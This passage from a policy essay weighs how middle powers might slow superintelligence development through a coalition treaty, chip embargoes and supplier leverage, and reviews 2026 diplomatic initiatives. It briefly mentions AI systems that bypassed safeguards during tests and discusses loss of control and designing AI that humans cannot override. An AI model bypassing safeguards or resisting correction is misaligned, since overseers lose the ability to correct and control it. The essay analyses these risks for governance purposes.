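| Adding Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| Adding India | 34% | 27% |

An alliance of democracies like the one Rasmussen proposes in *After the Rupture*, with about 30% of global GDP, would therefore probably not be enough. It would need India or several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

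Once the treaty was in force, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued increasingly dangerous AI research, the members would respond in steps:

1. They would tighten export controls.
2. They would impose sanctions on particular people or organisations.
3. They would stop most trade.
4. They would isolate the country economically.

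In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. The treaty would set the red lines and responses in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect. Because all members would act together, any retaliation would be spread across the coalition.

The pressure on outsiders would grow with membership because they would lose more trade, while members would still have more countries to trade with. Countries other than the United States and China produce about 57% of world GDP. If all of them joined, the coalition would have more than twice the output of the United States. If China joined too, the coalition would have about three-quarters of world GDP. Each superpower could therefore isolate the other by joining first, and this possibility is meant to turn a race into cooperation.

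The superpowers would have to stop the prohibited research and accept the same checks as everyone else. The treaty would take those checks from another agreement, such as the one drafted by Scher and colleagues, which includes training limits and chip monitoring. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

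The coalition most needs to monitor American companies, but its monitoring would be weakest there. Sales records could show how many chips went to a company, but inspectors could not see what the company did with them until the United States joined. Members would have to rely on spies, leaks and public statements to decide whether to start an embargo.

A less confrontational version would leave out the penalties. In March 2025, a Canadian research centre and the government's Privy Council Office held a workshop on AI and national security with about 30 participants, including intelligence officials. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, recommends that governments prevent AGI or superintelligence anywhere until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. If the leading powers won't cooperate yet, it recommends that other governments lay the foundations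 for agreements those powers could join later. This approach requires few resources and provokes nobody, but it works only if the leading powers change their minds for other reasons.

### Conquest or loss of control

Forethought's plan has a second stage for use if middle powers see the United States heading for total dominance. They would first demand a slowdown. They would also demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, so it might accept these demands in return for cooperation and safety from attack.

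Making the promise binding would be far more difficult than adding a rule to a chatbot. The United States would have to give up the ability to retrain the system, replace it or destroy the computers it ran on. It would have to give AI permanent military and political power, which the essay concedes might seem insane to Americans. Foreign inspectors would then have to judge whether the system could resist attempts to overrule it, a task the essay compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

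The two plans differ on the main danger. Forethought mainly worries that the United States will build superintelligence, keep control of it and dominate its allies. Conjecture and ControlAI also fear domination, but they think a race could just as well end in extinction or a great-power war. If loss of control is likely, an ally that helps the United States move faster is hastening its own destruction, and making AI harder for humans to override could remove the last chance to correct a mistake. If loss of control is unlikely, the coalition would sacrifice its members' trade and alliances to block a technology that might have made them rich.

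Both plans rely on the same leverage but use it in opposite ways. Forethought wants middle powers to keep supplying chips in exchange for access, while under the treaty they would withhold chips until research stops. The plans still overlap, because Forethought lists pressure for a pause among the possible benefits of stronger middle powers. A government unsure which danger is greater could begin by protecting its position in the supply chain, since both plans depend on it.

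### What supplier states could withhold

Several middle powers provide things that frontier developers can't quickly replace.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which no other company can make | Installed machines keep working for a while, and ASML needs American parts |
| Taiwan | Most of the advanced AI chips made today | It depends on the United States for protection against China |
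| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Micron, an American company, also makes it, and American troops help defend South Korea |
| Japan | Specialised chemicals, silicon wafers and chipmaking tools | Buyers hold stocks and can develop other suppliers |
| Gulf states | Investment, energy and sites for data centres | They need American chips and military protection |
| European Union | Hundreds of millions of wealthy customers | Developers can continue research without them |

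In 2019, during a dispute about wartime labour, Japan alarmed the chip industry by tightening its controls on three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea. South Korea reduced its dependence on Japan by funding domestic production and finding other suppliers, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts a similar response on a larger scale. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme, but the superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a few years.

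War on the Rocks notes that Japan and the Netherlands, which supply chipmaking tools, never completely matched the American controls on those tools. For example, they did not forbid their citizens to work in advanced Chinese chip factories. But declining to copy an American rule is much easier than cutting off American companies.

China has gone further. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a June 2025 deal in which China agreed to license rare-earth exports and the United States lifted new controls, allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. But China has a huge economy and doesn't rely on the American military for protection, so its success is little evidence of what Taiwan could do.

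The EU's leverage comes from its market. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want middle powers to combine their markets and admit only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits. Leicht doubts that this would work now. He thinks market rules influence foreign companies best when technical officials negotiate them quietly, and AI is now too prominent for that. A developer that found a European rule too annoying could ask the US government to retaliate.

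### Two decisions in the autumn of 2026

Middle powers have already started to cooperate, both on their own and under American leadership. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged democratic middle powers to work together against the breakdown of the world order (Emerson, *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, 2026). On 21 September Finland and Norway jointly warned of serious safety and security risks and of AI systems that had bypassed safeguards during tests (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

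Twenty countries and the EU supported the appeal, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). They included Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UAE, but not Britain. On 28 October leaders from 31 countries attended an online meeting about it, caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said they agreed that governments could not ignore warnings about AI. Experts will next discuss how to make AI safer and what international mechanisms might help, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Attendance grew quickly for an initiative five weeks old, but no government has yet promised to withhold anything from a developer.

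The other decision brought supplier states closer to Washington. On 15 November the State Department announced that nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists them as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. They agreed to act together against economic coercion and to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups.

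The declaration did not exempt its signatories from American controls. One day after the announcement, the United States issued its new chip rule, which lists Singapore among the countries that need licences.

Australia, Singapore and the UAE joined both initiatives, which are compatible because neither commits them to much that the other forbids. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds a similar pattern in South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay decisions, side with different powers on different issues and mediate between them. Such hedging keeps a country's options open, but the coalition treaty would eventually force a choice, because a member could not embargo American AI companies while helping to secure their supply chain.

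### Whether a coalition would hold together

Leicht calls the coalition proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop a superpower, and thinks this honesty shows that the strategy is unworkable. Members would have no way to back out gradually, and each could gain a great deal by defecting.

A government may be tempted to leave the coalition even if it sincerely wants it to succeed. Suppose the government values preventing superintelligence at 100 units, and its membership raises the coalition's chance of success by two percentage points. Staying is then worth 2 units to it, so an American offer of trade and AI access worth 3 would persuade it to leave. If Dutch membership raised the chance by 20 points, the Netherlands would be much harder to persuade, but Washington would also have much more reason to threaten it.

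Alex Amadori, who worked on the proposal, accepts that the United States could press members one at a time and that the first version did not deal with this. He suggests heavy penalties for leaving. In the example, a penalty worth 2 units would keep the first government in, provided the others stayed to impose it. He thinks the coalition would ultimately need governments that are deeply convinced of the danger. A leader who believes that even the best outcome of superintelligence would dissolve the nation has little reason to trade the nation for cheaper AI.

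A country that acts alone can face retaliation, as the Netherlands did in 2025. That September, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers faced shortages, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. Nexperia makes simple chips, and the stakes were far lower than they would be in an embargo on American AI.

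Other members could reduce Taiwan's economic losses by buying goods that the United States refused, but none could replace the American forces that China would have to consider before invading. Taiwan may therefore be the middle power least able to use its leverage over AI, even though that leverage is among the greatest. Leicht thinks countries in the chip supply chain might still try to halt AI development if they felt sufficiently threatened, even though doing so would ruin their own economies.

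Even a united coalition could impose a chip embargo too late to delay superintelligence by much. Suppose a developer needs ten times its present effective compute to build superintelligence. If its chip stock quadruples every year and better algorithms triple what each chip can achieve, it gets there in about 11 months. If an embargo stopped all new chips, better algorithms alone would take about 25 months to produce the same gain. But if AI systems were already improving algorithms tenfold a year, the embargo would lengthen the wait only from seven or eight months to 12. An embargo therefore causes a much shorter delay once AI does most of the research, which is also when frightened governments would be most likely to impose one.

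A superpower that expected victory within a few years might also accept enormous economic losses. Amadori replies that sanctions could at least slow its programme while the coalition prepared a stronger military deterrent. Such a deterrent would bring back the dangers of sabotage and retaliation, and most of the countries making the threats would be weaker than their target.

Leicht proposes that middle powers spend their money on withstanding AI instead of trying to control its development. They could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and fund technology that helps defenders more than attackers. A government can do this without US or Chinese approval, and European and East Asian countries that are already rearming have budgets to draw on. These measures would protect them best against criminals and weaker AI systems, but might not help much against an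 uncontrolled superintelligence.
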